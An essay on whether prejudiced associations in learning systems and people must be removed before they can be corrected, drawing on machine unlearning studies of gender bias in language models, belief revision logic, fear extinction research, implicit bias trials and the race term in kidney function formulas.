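# Removing learned associations to correct prejudice in learning systems

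## What it means to remove a learned association

Machine learning systems get most of their behaviour from data. A language model, for example, learns that nurses are usually women from training text in which "nurse" and "she" often appear together. An association is a learned link of this kind, which makes a system expect or produce one thing given another. A learning system could do nothing without associations, so the only ones that need correcting are those that are prejudiced or that were true when people collected the data but are now out of date. One view is that a system that has learned a prejudiced association stays prejudiced until someone removes the association itself, even if it has been hidden or the system has been taught something better on top of it.

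Whether that is right depends largely on what "prejudiced" means. The psychologist Gordon Allport considered several definitions in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), which Anderson, Coures and colleagues compare in *The Origins of Prejudice*. The shortest is "thinking ill of others without sufficient warrant". Allport thought it too brief, and conceded that it is hard to say how much fact a judgment needs behind it. A more useful passage offers a test. Everyone prejudges, but a prejudgment becomes a prejudice only if it is "not reversible when exposed to new knowledge", so a person who can correct a mistaken prejudgment is not prejudiced.

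Later psychologists have criticised Allport's account, but his reversibility test is useful here because it can be applied to a machine. Allport also describes ethnic prejudice as an antipathy and says that prejudiced people grow emotional when contradicted, but neither description fits a language model that defaults to one pronoun for nurses. Testing reversibility only requires checking whether the model's output changes when new knowledge is supplied, either in the prompt (for example, an earlier sentence mentioning that the nurse is called Robert) or through further training.

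Allport's test requires only reversal, not removal. The claim about learning systems depends on the further premise that an association cannot be reversed while the system still retains it, which is the part worth debating.

### Where a model keeps "nurse, she"

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, gave the language model GPT-2 the words "The nurse said that" and measured the probabilities of the next word. "She" got about 22.4 per cent and "he" about 3.1 per cent, a ratio of "he" to "she" of 0.14, where a model with no preference would score 1. When "man" replaced "nurse", "he" got 31.5 per cent and "she" 2.4 per cent, a ratio of 13.1. The researchers made the same kind of comparison over 2,873 sentences about 169 professions. They concluded that the association came from training, because the average effect of the swap was 112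 in the trained model but only 0.12 in a copy of the same size with random weights.

GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by present standards, but newer models still associate occupations with gender. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) compared 22 language models and found that almost all of them use "she" too often for occupations stereotyped as female. *ProText* (2026) had models rewrite passages that contained no gendered pronouns, and the models added "she" for "nurse" and "he" for "doctor".

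A neural network stores what it learns in its weights, a very long list of numbers. It turns a sentence into numbers, multiplies and adds them with the weights through a stack of layers, and produces probabilities for the next word. No single weight holds the association between "nurse" and "female", so nobody can find and delete it the way a clerk deletes a row from a database. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) bases much of its argument on this difference between models and databases.

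Some weights matter more than others. In a small GPT-2 with 144 attention heads (the components that carry information from one word to another), Vig and colleagues found that 10 heads were enough to produce the effect of all 144 on a test of which person a pronoun refers to. A result like this makes it seem possible to remove an association by finding the few components responsible and switching them off.

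Two attempts from 2026 were less successful. In *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, D'Souza (2026) looked for the neurons that carry the strongest stereotype signal and set them to zero, but this barely changed the likelihood of stereotyped output. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) switched off the 50 neurons in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B that contributed most to guesses of gender from stereotyped words. The average probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 68 to 47 per cent. But where gender is part of the word's meaning, as in "woman" and "she", the probability of the correct answer also fell, from 91 to 80 per cent. The model uses many of the same components for stereotyped guesses and for correct answers about gender. Veloso and Schütze warn that the operation would have looked like a success on a benchmark that scores only stereotypes.

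### Suppression, outweighing and removal

The possible repairs are easier to tell apart in a much simpler machine, a program that only counts. Suppose its training text has 900 sentences in which "nurse" goes with "she" and 100 in which it goes with "he", so the program produces "she" nine times out of ten. Its owner wants an even split and could get one in three ways.

The owner can leave the counts alone and add a rule that tosses a coin whenever the word is "nurse". This is suppression, because the association stays in the system and the rule keeps it out of some outputs. If someone switches the rule off, the system immediately returns to nine out of ten.

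The owner can instead outweigh the association by adding 800 new sentences about male nurses, which brings the counts to 900 each. The old evidence for the association remains, so if a later update loses the new sentences, the old ratio returns.

The owner can instead delete 800 of the "she" sentences, which leaves 100 of each and no old ratio to go back to. This is removal, and it requires the system to behave under every test as if it had never learned the association.

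All three programs now produce "she" half the time, so their pronouns alone don't distinguish them. The second program is also a problem for the claim, because new evidence from its owner reversed its prejudgment and nothing was removed. By Allport's test, a plain counter is therefore not prejudiced, and correcting it doesn't require removal. If the claim holds for neural networks, it must be because they learn in some way that a counter does not. One obvious difference is that a network keeps no separate counts to subtract 800 from.

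In real models, suppression usually means filtering the output or alignment training, a later phase that teaches a model to give answers that people prefer or rules allow. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) gives a suggestive example from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in 2024. Asked to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and", the model offered five sentences that alternated between "she" and "he". The researchers then raised an internal feature, which they had labelled as awareness of gender bias, to five times its normal maximum. The model now answered that the sentence typically continues with a feminine pronoun, because nursing has historically been a female profession. The association was evidently still available when the model alternated pronouns. This is weak evidence of a hidden prejudice, however, because the second answer reads more like knowledge that people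 link nurses with women than an assumption that this nurse is a woman.

In *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025) draw on the philosophy of knowledge to distinguish three modes of forgetting. The strongest is never knowing something, or forgetting it so exactly that the result is the same. Their example is the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.0, which Stability AI trained from scratch after filtering explicit pictures out of the data. The middle mode is knowing something and then forgetting it imperfectly. In their hypothetical example, a language model has absorbed false accusations of fraud against a man named Dorian. Engineers adjust the model's weights to weaken the link, but traces may remain. The weakest mode is knowing something but not acting on it, as when GitHub added a filter to its coding assistant Copilot to block exact copies of public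 code without changing the model.

The strongest mode of forgetting corresponds to removal and the weakest to suppression. Imperfect forgetting is attempted removal that does not fully succeed. The scheme does not include outweighing, because it involves no forgetting.

Aslam and colleagues hold that suppression can be inadequate even if the filter never leaks. They compare it to a state that records where its citizens go and promises never to look at the records. The citizens object to the state having the records at all. This argument is persuasive for personal data but less so for a stereotype, because the link between "nurse" and "she" belongs to no one, and if it never affected an output, it would be hard to name anyone it wronged. The case against suppressing a prejudice therefore has to rest mostly on the practical worry that suppression fails.

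### Unlearning records and unlearning patterns

Machine unlearning research tries to remove the influence of chosen data or knowledge from a trained model without fully retraining it. The forget set is the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the data whose influence should be kept.

Unlearning is judged against the model that training would have produced without the data to be forgotten. Write D for all the training data, F for the forget set, R for the retain set, and A for the training procedure. The original model is then A(D), and the retrained reference, trained from scratch on R alone, is A(R). An unlearning method U takes the original model and the forget set and returns a new model, U(A(D), F). *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines unlearning as exact if this new model and A(R) have the same probability distribution.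 The definition uses distributions because training involves chance, so two runs on identical data end with different weights. Agreement on a finite list of prompts is not enough to meet it. Approximate methods aim only to come close to the distribution of A(R). A few come with a mathematical proof of how close they get, which is called certified unlearning, but most do not.

The words "from scratch" matter in that definition. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with an image classifier that had learned from a huge general photo collection, trained it further on ten classes, and compared 12 ways to make it forget one of them. One method was to return to the general model and repeat only the further training, this time without pictures of birds. Accuracy on birds dropped to zero. They then took the original classifier's internal values for bird features, amplified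 the difference tenfold, and wrote them into a middle layer of the retrained one. Accuracy on birds rose to between 96 and 100 per cent, depending on the layer. They conclude that the general training had left features which the retraining never changed, and that most of the 12 methods only suppress what was learned. Because the test supplies bird information from outside, it shows that the later layers can still use such features, but not that the model would produce them unaided.

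A larger difficulty is that all of these terms suit individual records, while a prejudice is a pattern across many of them. Bogen and colleagues use "removal" only for taking particular items out of the training data, and they stress that it cannot target what a model has generalised across many items. In one of their examples, no single high-school chemistry lesson contains the recipe for a toxic molecule, but the formula may follow from the course as a whole, and it would be absurd to delete the whole course.

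The same problem arises with the association between nurses and women. A sentence about a woman who works as a nurse is neither false nor a fault in the data. If the forget set contains only sentences where "she" follows "nurse", a model retrained on the rest could relearn the association from nurses called Mary and nurses with husbands. If it contains every sentence that mentions a nurse, the retrained model will not learn what a nurse is. Bogen and colleagues describe the same problem with Spiderman. A forget set of copyrighted pictures misses people in Halloween costumes, while one that covers spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue removes far more than intended. For this reason, they put "gold standard", the usual name for retraining from scratch, in quotation marks.

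A stereotype therefore often has no agreed forget set, and so no retrained reference either. Someone has to decide what a model without the prejudice would do. Vig and colleagues treat equal odds for "he" and "she" as unbiased. Another possible standard is the actual share of men among nurses, which would lead to a different conclusion about whether the prejudice had been removed from the same model.

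### What the tests can detect

A behavioural test checks whether the association shows in the model's answers, but only for the questions the tester thought to ask. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from the model's internal activations, and it tests whether that information is still readable. A relearning test trains the model briefly and checks whether the knowledge comes back faster than a model without it would learn it.

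Behavioural tests are the easiest to pass without removing the association. *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, by Gao, Unal and colleagues, shows that adjusting only the final step of an image classifier, which turns internal features into a label, can reduce accuracy on the forgotten class to almost zero without affecting the other classes. The internal features stay the same. A probe would detect the information that remains in them, but probes can also give false positives. As Vig and colleagues point out, a probe finds a correlation, and a model may carry information that it never uses in its predictions.

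Relearning tests more directly whether any of the association is left. The LessWrong post *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* explains that relearning often succeeds because what people see as one ability is part of how the network has compressed all its training, rather than a separate module. A method that changes only the behaviour therefore leaves the underlying structure ready for use. Xu and colleagues ask that the reference model go through the same extra training, because some of what looks like recovery may be ordinary learning. A model that had never linked nurses with women might well pick up the link from a few hundred sentences, and without a reference model for comparison, a tester would mistake this new learning for a leftover association.

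## Whether a belief must be removed before it can be corrected

The best argument that correcting a belief requires removing it comes from classical logic, in which every sentence follows from a contradiction. A person who believes that Robin is a woman, and then also accepts that Robin is not a woman, is committed to believing everything, including that Paris is in Peru. To learn anything from the new information about Robin, they have to give up the old belief. The logic of belief revision makes this argument precise.

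### Removing one belief to add another

In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published what is still the standard theory of belief change, called AGM after their initials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) sets out its three operations. K stands for a belief set, which contains all the sentences a reasoner accepts and everything that follows from them. Expansion, written K + p, adds a sentence p and its consequences and takes nothing away. Contraction, K ÷ p, gives up p, along with enough other beliefs that p no longer follows from the rest. Revision, K * p, adds p while keeping the whole set consistent. With ¬ for "not", the Levi identity, named after the philosopher Isaac Levi, defines revision in terms of the other two operations:

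K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Suppose someone believes that Robin is a nurse and that every nurse is a woman. Their belief set K then also contains "Robin is a woman". Now they learn p, "Robin is not a woman". The first step, the contraction K ÷ ¬p, must remove "Robin is a woman" (¬p) and also one of the other two beliefs, because together they imply it. The second step adds p. If the first step removed "every nurse is a woman", the person has corrected a stereotype by removing it. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) similarly describes contraction as the operation for an agent that needs to "unlearn" something, often to make room for an update.

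But the person could also keep "every nurse is a woman" and conclude that Robin is not a nurse. The Levi identity allows either choice. To decide, AGM ranks beliefs by how much they explain and how useful they are, a ranking called epistemic entrenchment, and removes the least entrenched first. Gärdenfors proposed that laws of nature should generally outrank single facts. That is sensible in physics, but a person who treats a stereotype as a law will give up the fact about Robin every time. Such a person stays prejudiced despite removing a belief at each revision, as the theory requires.

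The identity also requires contraction only when K contains ¬p. Otherwise, revision is just expansion by p. Few people believe that every nurse is a woman, and most who hold the stereotype believe something like "nurses are usually women". That is consistent with Robin being a man, so under AGM they can add the new fact and keep the stereotype.

Even when an old belief must be removed, the correction can sometimes be added first. A belief base lists a reasoner's basic beliefs without all their consequences. A reasoner with a belief base can add p, tolerate the contradiction temporarily, and then remove ¬p, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls external revision. This does not work with a belief set, which includes all the consequences. Since everything follows from a contradiction, all contradictory belief sets are identical, and no later removal could restore what the reasoner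 used to believe.

AGM contraction also leaves traces of the beliefs it removes. One of its rules, called Recovery, requires that removing p from a belief set K and then adding it back return every belief in K. In symbols, K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p. The contracted set can satisfy this only if it keeps a sentence of the form "if p, then q" for every old belief q. The encyclopedia gives an example of how odd the result can be. Someone believes that George is a mass murderer, and therefore a criminal. They learn something that makes them give up "George is a criminal", so they must also give up "George is a mass murderer". When they later learn that George is a shoplifter, they again believe he is a criminal, and under Recovery they must again believe he is a mass murderer. Philosophers argue about Recovery more than about any other AGM rule, and contraction on belief bases does not satisfy it. A learning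 system that did satisfy it would fail a relearning test, because a small, true reminder would restore the whole old belief.

### Keeping a record of reasons

Two people can hold the same beliefs and still respond differently to a correction. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will back a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately. Bob infers the second from the first, because he believes Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party backs it. When both learn that the party will not back it, Abe still expects Smith to vote yes, but Bob now expects her to vote no. Asking them beforehand about the party and Smith's vote would not have shown this difference.

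A truth maintenance system is a program that records such connections. Jon Doyle built an influential one in 1979, and *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle 1992) explains how it works. Each recorded reason consists of a conclusion, the things the system must believe to reach it, and the things it must not believe. For example, a reason might lead the system to conclude "Robin is a woman" if it believes "Robin is a nurse" and does not believe "Robin is a man". The system accepts a conclusion if at least one non-circular chain of reasons supports it, and drops it when the last such chain fails.

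Deleting one reason may therefore leave the belief in place. The link between nurses and women survives if other reasons support it, as with a forget set of "she" sentences. But a truth maintenance system can at least list the remaining reasons, which a neural network cannot do.

The system can also correct itself without deleting anything. When the rest of the program reports a contradiction, a procedure called dependency-directed backtracking looks for an assumption that led to it. The procedure defeats that assumption by supplying a new reason to believe something on its "must not believe" list. As Doyle stresses, it never tries to remove a reason or a premise. In the example, the system comes to believe that Robin is a man and stops concluding that Robin is a woman, although the old reason is still recorded. This shows that a conclusion can be reversed while its old support remains. But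 the system would make the same assumption about the next nurse, because it has corrected only its conclusion about Robin and not the general expectation.

Gärdenfors objected that keeping track of the reasons for beliefs takes more work than it is worth. He and the philosopher Gilbert Harman also thought it unrealistic, because in experiments people rarely remember why they believe something and often go on believing it after the evidence for it has been discredited. Doyle answered that a useful program does not have to think like a person. He also argued that AGM's ranking of beliefs would take at least as much work to maintain if it held the same information. A person who has forgotten why they hold a belief cannot tell when its basis has gone, so they may keep the belief even after its source is discredited.

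Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, found nearly the opposite problem in language models. They gave ten open-weight models three candidates with scores and told them to choose whoever had priority, or otherwise whoever had the highest score. They stated that B had priority, and every model chose B. They then withdrew that statement and asked again. In half the cases another candidate had the highest score, so the answer should have changed, and the models got 93.1 per cent right. In the other half B also had the highest score, so the answer should have stayed the same, and the models got only 46.7 per cent right.

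The models dropped conclusions that still had support, as if losing one argument for B were evidence against B. They did not keep conclusions that had lost their support. Two sets of logic puzzles showed the same pattern, but a test about tracking events in short stories showed a mild version of the reverse. Letting the models reason briefly before answering raised the 46.7 per cent figure to 74.5 per cent. Instructions to review the remaining evidence helped by only about 3 percentage points on average across the four tasks. Further training on a task improved results on that task by 31 to 53 points, depending on the task, but training on the candidate task improved results on the others by only 2 to 6 points.

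One experiment by Park and colleagues comes close to testing removal. They blocked the last position in the prompt from drawing directly on the model's own earlier answer. If that answer had been preventing correction, blocking it should have raised accuracy substantially, but accuracy on the candidate task rose by only 0.9 points in cases where B was still right. Blocking the original evidence instead lowered it by 12.3 points. The test is partial because information can still reach the new answer by other routes. The models are also modest in size by current standards, with at most 32 billion parameters, and the results concern only beliefs acquired from a prompt. Associations learned in training may be much harder to correct.

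### Correcting by weight of evidence

AGM treats belief as all or nothing, but most stereotypes are matters of degree, and the case for removing them before correcting them is much weaker. A learner like the counting program, with records of 900 women nurses and 100 men, estimates a 90 per cent chance that a nurse is a woman. If it then receives records of 500 more women and 500 more men, it has 1,400 women among 2,000 nurses, and its estimate falls to 70 per cent without anything being removed.

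The trouble is how long the rest takes. After n balanced records the learner's expectation is

(900 + n/2) / (1,000 + n) = 1/2 + 400 / (1,000 + n)

The old records contain 400 more women than an even split would. Adding balanced records doesn't reduce that surplus but spreads it over a larger total. Lowering the share of women to 55 per cent takes 7,000 balanced records, and lowering it to 51 per cent takes 39,000. A person who met one new nurse a week would need about 135 years to meet 7,000. If the learner instead drops the old records and keeps only the first 1,000 balanced ones, the share is immediately 50 per cent.

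Whether a learner should drop its old records depends on what, if anything, is wrong with them. Records of hospitals fifty years ago are poor evidence about today's, so the learner loses little by discarding them. It could also keep them but give them less weight. If each old record counts for a tenth of a new one, the expectation after 1,000 balanced records is 590 out of 1,100, or about 54 per cent. But if the old records are accurate and current, and the balanced ones come from one unusual hospital, then 90 per cent was about right, and dropping the old records would quickly make the learner worse informed.

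There is one kind of learner that evidence cannot move at all. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis h after evidence e:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

Under Bayes' theorem, if the starting probability P(h), called the prior, is zero, it stays zero whatever the evidence is. Someone who gives no chance to the hypothesis that women can do mathematics will still give it none after meeting a thousand women mathematicians. The logical counterpart in belief revision is Makinson's screened revision, in which certain core beliefs are immune and the reasoner rejects any input that conflicts with them. For these learners, the claim that a belief must be removed before it can be corrected is true in a way, since more evidence is useless and someone has to change the system itself. But they need to lose the immunity rather than the belief itself. If the prior is raised from zero to 1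 per cent, seven independent observations, each twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, will bring the hypothesis's probability to 56 per cent.

Neural networks do not fit the counting example well, because they keep no running total and, unlike a counter, are affected by the order of the records. A network trained on new material alone often loses what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Because the latest material can matter far more than its share of the whole, a correction may need many fewer than 7,000 examples. For the same reason, later training on ordinary text can undo the correction.

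This forgetting could be called a contraction in the sense that the network's answers change, but some of the old association may still be in the weights. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) uses the term in this sense. It shows how to model the training of small networks, whose inputs and outputs are all zeros and ones, as a series of AGM-style revisions and contractions, with a network's beliefs inferred from its inputs and outputs.

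### When a prejudiced belief fits the evidence

Another advantage of the counting learner over real ones is that it gives every record the same weight. In *The Epistemology of Prejudice*, Begby argues that people reasonably give some records more weight than others. He uses "prejudice" for any negative and false stereotype about a social group, however the person came to hold it, and leaves open whether a prejudiced person has made any mistake in reasoning. Allport instead defines a prejudice by its resistance to new knowledge.

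His main example is Solomon, a character whom the philosopher Nomy Arpaly invented and Miranda Fricker later used. Solomon grows up in a small, isolated farming community. He has never met a woman who showed a talent for abstract thinking, and everyone around him says women have none. Arpaly and Fricker agree that he is not to blame for believing it. Then he goes to university and meets women who are plainly good at it. They say that if he still doesn't change his mind, he is irrational and prejudiced.

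Begby replies that this would follow only if Solomon believed something about all women. Stereotypes are more like what linguists call generics, such as "ducks lay eggs", which is true although male ducks lay none. Solomon more plausibly believes that women are less intelligent on average, with a good deal of overlap between the sexes. He would then expect some very intelligent women to exist, and to find them at a university, which selects for intelligence. In Bayesian terms, meeting them is about as likely if he is wrong as if he is right, so it should hardly change his belief. If he had thought so little of women that those at university did surprise him, he could narrow the supposed gap and still believe that there is one.

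Begby calls prejudices epistemically insidious because once a person has one, it affects how they interpret later evidence. This gives the claim about removal better support than plain counting does. Suppose the learner with 900 and 100 records counts every contrary record as half a record. After 1,000 balanced records, it expects a woman 80 per cent of the time instead of 70. Its estimate never falls below two thirds however many more balanced records arrive, so they cannot outweigh the prejudice.

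Deleting the old records may not help either. If the learner keeps halving contrary records, it will settle at two thirds again. Deletion works only if the old belief caused the halving, and often something else did. In *Prejudice*, a review of Begby's 2021 book of the same name, McKenna describes what Begby calls evidential preemption, in which the people who pass on a belief also warn against trusting anyone who denies it. Someone could give up the belief, keep the warning, and remain just as hard to correct. McKenna also notes that Begby mostly shows how a prejudiced belief could be justified, which leaves it unclear how many actual prejudices are justified.

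Vinten (2025), in *On Prejudice*, defends Allport and Fricker against Begby. His best argument comes from M. Giulia Napolitano, who separates two kinds of generic. "American barns are red" describes how common something is, and barns of other colours count against it. "Sea turtles are long-lived" describes what sea turtles are like by nature, and stays true even though most of them die young. Napolitano and Vinten think prejudices are claims about nature. "Women earn less than men" is true as a statistic, and believing it is not a prejudice. If Solomon thinks that women are by nature worse at abstract thinking, the relevant evidence includes far more than the number of clever women. At university he will learn that most disciplines long excluded women, hear from others that he is wrong, and meet able women whose ability he cannot attribute to anything exceptional. Given all this evidence,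 he ought to change his mind.

This seems right about Solomon, though Napolitano herself grants that it doesn't prove prejudice can never be rational. Vinten's other objections are to Begby's definition, and some are stronger than others. The working definition in Begby's 2021 book no longer requires a stereotype to be false, so it would seem to count as prejudices both a low opinion of neo-Nazis and a doctor's accurate belief that the patients in some group tend to die young. The definition in the earlier paper does require falsehood, so it avoids both problems. But it leaves out a case from Thomas Kelly, in which someone decides without evidence that a particular man is a bad person. This is a prejudice by any ordinary standard, even though it involves no group.

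Neither side asks Solomon to forget his village. If he learns that the women there had no schooling, he can keep every memory of them but see that those memories are not evidence about women's nature. He then discounts the old evidence without deleting it or outweighing it with new evidence, much as a truth maintenance system defeats a reason but keeps it on file. A system that only counts cases cannot do this, because it does not represent why its records came out as they did. Vinten concedes that Allport's test needs a fuller account of which new knowledge should overturn a belief. Solomon, for example, might keep his belief after meeting a thousand more women students but give it up after reading one good history of women's education.

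### Fear that comes back

Solomon is an idealised reasoner. Animal experiments show more directly what happens to an association when experience contradicts it. A researcher repeatedly plays a tone followed by a mild electric shock, until the tone alone makes a rat freeze. The researcher then keeps playing the tone without the shock, and the rat gradually stops freezing. Psychologists call this second stage extinction.

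An influential theory from the 1970s, the Rescorla–Wagner model, treats extinction as the reverse of learning. For a single signal, the strength V of the association changes on each trial by a fixed fraction a of the error in prediction:

change in V = a × (λ − V)

Here λ is 1 if the shock comes and 0 if it does not. With a at 0.3, ten tones without a shock bring V from 1 down to about 0.03. The rat should end up more or less where it began, with the association gone. *The computational nature of memory modification* (2017) reports wide agreement that this prediction is wrong, because the fear can return in at least three ways:

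- In spontaneous recovery, it returns with the passage of time.
- In renewal, it returns when the animal hears the tone somewhere other than the place where extinction happened.
- In reinstatement, it returns after the animal receives a shock without any tone.

Spontaneous recovery is the most telling of these, because the fear can return without the animal learning anything new after extinction. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* (2022) describes an experiment by Quirk in which groups of rats spent between 0 and 14 days after extinction in their home cages, with no tones or shocks. The longer they had waited, the more they froze. In *Enhancement of extinction memory by pharmacological and behavioral interventions* (2017), researchers tested rats a day after extinction and again 7 to 28 days later, and also found that extinction suppressed the fear only temporarily.

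The usual explanation is that extinction leaves the first memory in place and adds a second, in which the tone means safety. According to *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* (2019), the surroundings help determine which of these competing memories the animal acts on, and the memory of safety is tied more closely to the place where the animal acquired it. In a new place, where the tone could mean either thing, the animal tends to respond with fear. Outweighing thus seems to have a drawback that doesn't appear in the counting example. An animal may apply a correction only in circumstances like those in which it learned it, whereas a counter's new records count equally everywhere.

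Fear does not always return after extinction. *A novelty-retrieval-extinction paradigm leads to persistent attenuation of remote fear memories*, a 2020 study of mice, tested a month-old fear of a tone. The researchers put the mice in an unfamiliar open space for five minutes, and two hours later gave them a procedure that combines a reminder of the tone with extinction training. They found no spontaneous recovery a month later, and no renewal or reinstatement. Groups in the recovery experiment had only nine or ten mice, so this is a promising procedure but not a general method. All three tests measure behaviour, so it is hard to say whether the old memory was gone or just very well suppressed.

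### Trials on implicit bias

Psychologists have tried something similar on people's social associations. They usually measure these with the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a timed sorting task. If someone sorts faster when White faces share a key with pleasant words than when Black faces do, the test records an implicit preference for White people.

In 2014 Calvin Lai and colleagues compared 17 short interventions meant to weaken the implicit preference for white people over Black people in participants who were not Black. *The use of virtual reality in studying prejudice and its reduction* reports that eight worked. The successful ones mostly showed people examples that contradicted the stereotype, repeatedly paired Black faces with good things, or taught a strategy for overriding the bias. Asking people to take another person's perspective did not work, nor did appealing to egalitarian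 values. No intervention consistently changed people's openly stated preferences.

In a 2016 follow-up, Lai and colleagues retested the successful interventions with a delay of between several hours and several days, and none of them still had an effect. *Performance-related feedback as a strategy to overcome spontaneous occupational stereotypes*, which describes both trials, gives the number of initially successful interventions as nine, but the result after the delay is the same on either count.

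In 2019, Patrick Forscher and colleagues published a meta-analysis of nearly 500 studies. According to *A Brief Online Implicit Bias Intervention for School Mental Health Clinicians* (2022), the effects on implicit bias were small to moderate, and the great majority of the studies were one-off laboratory procedures whose effects did not last. *Interventions designed to reduce implicit prejudices and implicit stereotypes* (2019) reviewed trials in settings outside the laboratory and could not identify any intervention reliable enough for practical use.

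*Initial evaluation of an intervention to address provider implicit bias*, a small pilot from 2025, followed people for longer. It tested 36 people who treat children with sickle cell disease. Before the intervention, 29 of them showed a preference for White adult faces, and three months afterwards 28 did. For children's faces, the number fell from 34 to 29. That could be a real improvement, but a change of five people in so small a group is weak evidence.

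These results resemble spontaneous recovery, which suggests that the interventions covered an old association with a weak new one. But people may also have relearned the association. The rats stayed in cages where nothing could teach them the fear again, while people in the trials went home to the same films, news and neighbourhoods that had probably taught them the association. Relearning seems too slow to fully explain a return within hours, but over weeks or months the two explanations predict much the same thing. Removing the association would not help people for long if their surroundings soon taught it to them again.

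Associations do change over longer periods. *Why Antibias Interventions (Need Not) Fail* (2022) reports that over 13 years, implicit attitudes and stereotypes about race, gender and sexual orientation became more egalitarian across the population, but negative attitudes towards elderly and disabled people did not lessen. The data don't show what caused the change, but they make it unlikely that these associations are permanent or that they change only when someone sets out to remove them.

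### Acting fairly while the association remains

Most people care more about how they are treated than about what the IAT records, and the two are less closely related than researchers once hoped. *Twenty Years After Implicit Association Test* (2022), an editorial reviewing the research, concludes that the test predicts behaviour weakly and adds almost nothing to what self-reports already predict. One reason is that a score reflects both a person's associations and their ability to override them and find the right key.

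The weak correlation has two possible explanations. People may often have a biased association and behave well anyway, in which case fair treatment does not require removing it. Or the test may measure associations poorly, in which case the trials are weaker evidence than they seem about whether anyone's associations came back. The correlation alone doesn't show which explanation is right, or whether a particular doctor with a strong preference for White faces gives all patients the same care.

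Some work supports the first reading. According to *A Brief Online Implicit Bias Intervention for School Mental Health Clinicians*, the few programmes that had a lasting effect on behaviour were made for a specific audience and aimed at bias in one identified process. Giving people a better way to make a particular decision may be easier than changing what comes to mind. Begby makes a related point about Solomon, who could recognise the ability of every woman he meets at university and still hold his false view of women in general. Conversely, Vinten notes that people follow social scripts they don't believe in because departing from them has bad consequences. A group can therefore go on treating women as the stereotype says after most of its members have stopped believing it.

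A person can sometimes act fairly despite a prejudiced association because they lack the information that would trigger it. An examiner who marks typed scripts without names cannot easily mark women down, whatever the examiner thinks of women. The protection lasts as long as the scripts stay anonymous and nothing in them, such as the choice of topic, reveals the writer's gender.

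## The race term in kidney function formulas

Laboratories in the United States used to estimate kidney function with a formula that gave Black patients a result about 16 per cent higher than other patients of the same age and sex with the same blood test result. It was still the country's most common formula when researchers developed a version without race in 2021, according to *Previous eGFR Equations for Reference*, a page from NIDDK, the American government's kidney research institute. Unlike Solomon's belief or a rat's fear, this association was visible in the formula as a single number, 1.159, which anyone could delete.

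The formula estimates the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), which is how many millilitres of fluid the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted to a standard body size. Measuring GFR directly is slow and expensive, so doctors usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that comes mainly from muscle. Healthy kidneys clear creatinine from the blood, so a high level suggests the kidneys are working badly. But people with more muscle or a high-protein diet also tend to have higher levels, and some drugs raise them.

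### Where the multiplier came from

*Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) traces the multiplier to a 1999 formula based on 1,628 patients in a study of diet and kidney disease. The researchers had measured each patient's GFR directly. They found that Black patients had more creatinine in their blood than white patients with the same GFR, age and sex, and they fitted a multiplier of 1.21 to account for this difference. To explain the difference, they cited earlier studies reporting that Black people have more muscle on average. Mohottige and colleagues object that those studies used poorly chosen samples and unvalidated ways of measuring muscle. The staff of the 1999 study had also assigned race by skin colour, and the analysis counted 127 Hispanic, Asian and other patients as white.

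In 2009 a research group called the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) fitted a new formula to 8,254 people from ten studies. For a man with creatinine above 0.9 mg/dL, it is:

GFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

The pattern behind the 1.159 multiplier was in the data, but it was a mistake to treat it as a fact about Black people everywhere, whatever had caused it. Many of the Black participants came from one trial of people with high blood pressure, nearly half of whom had incomes below $15,000 a year. The formula later performed poorly in South Africa and Ghana, and the multiplier led to large overestimates in two groups of people of African descent in Europe.

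The formula was prejudiced about individuals by Allport's test. A doctor might know that a Black patient was frail and had very little muscle, but the formula had no input for muscle mass and still raised the patient's result by 16 per cent. The people who maintained the formula were able to change their minds, and they eventually did.

### One blood test, three results

For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 1.5 mg/dL, the formula multiplies 141 by 0.539 (1.5/0.9 raised to the power −1.209) and by 0.704 (0.993 raised to the power 50), which gives a GFR of about 54. If the man is Black, the race multiplier raises this to 62. A GFR that stays below 60 counts as chronic kidney disease, so the same blood test could lead to a diagnosis for a white man but not for a Black man.

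The 2021 formula for the same range is:

GFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

This gives 142 × 0.542 × 0.733, or about 56, whatever the man's race.

The difference mattered most to people who needed a transplant. In the United States, patients can start accruing waiting time once their GFR falls to 20. A Black patient whose estimate would have been 20 without the multiplier had an official result of 23, and had to get sicker before starting to accrue time. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) reports that the calculation delayed Black patients' access to transplants for years.

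In July 2020 the two main American kidney organisations set up a task force to reconsider the use of race. After ten months of work, it recommended that every laboratory in the country switch to the 2021 formula immediately, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of other medical specialties and institutions have also moved away from race-based tools.

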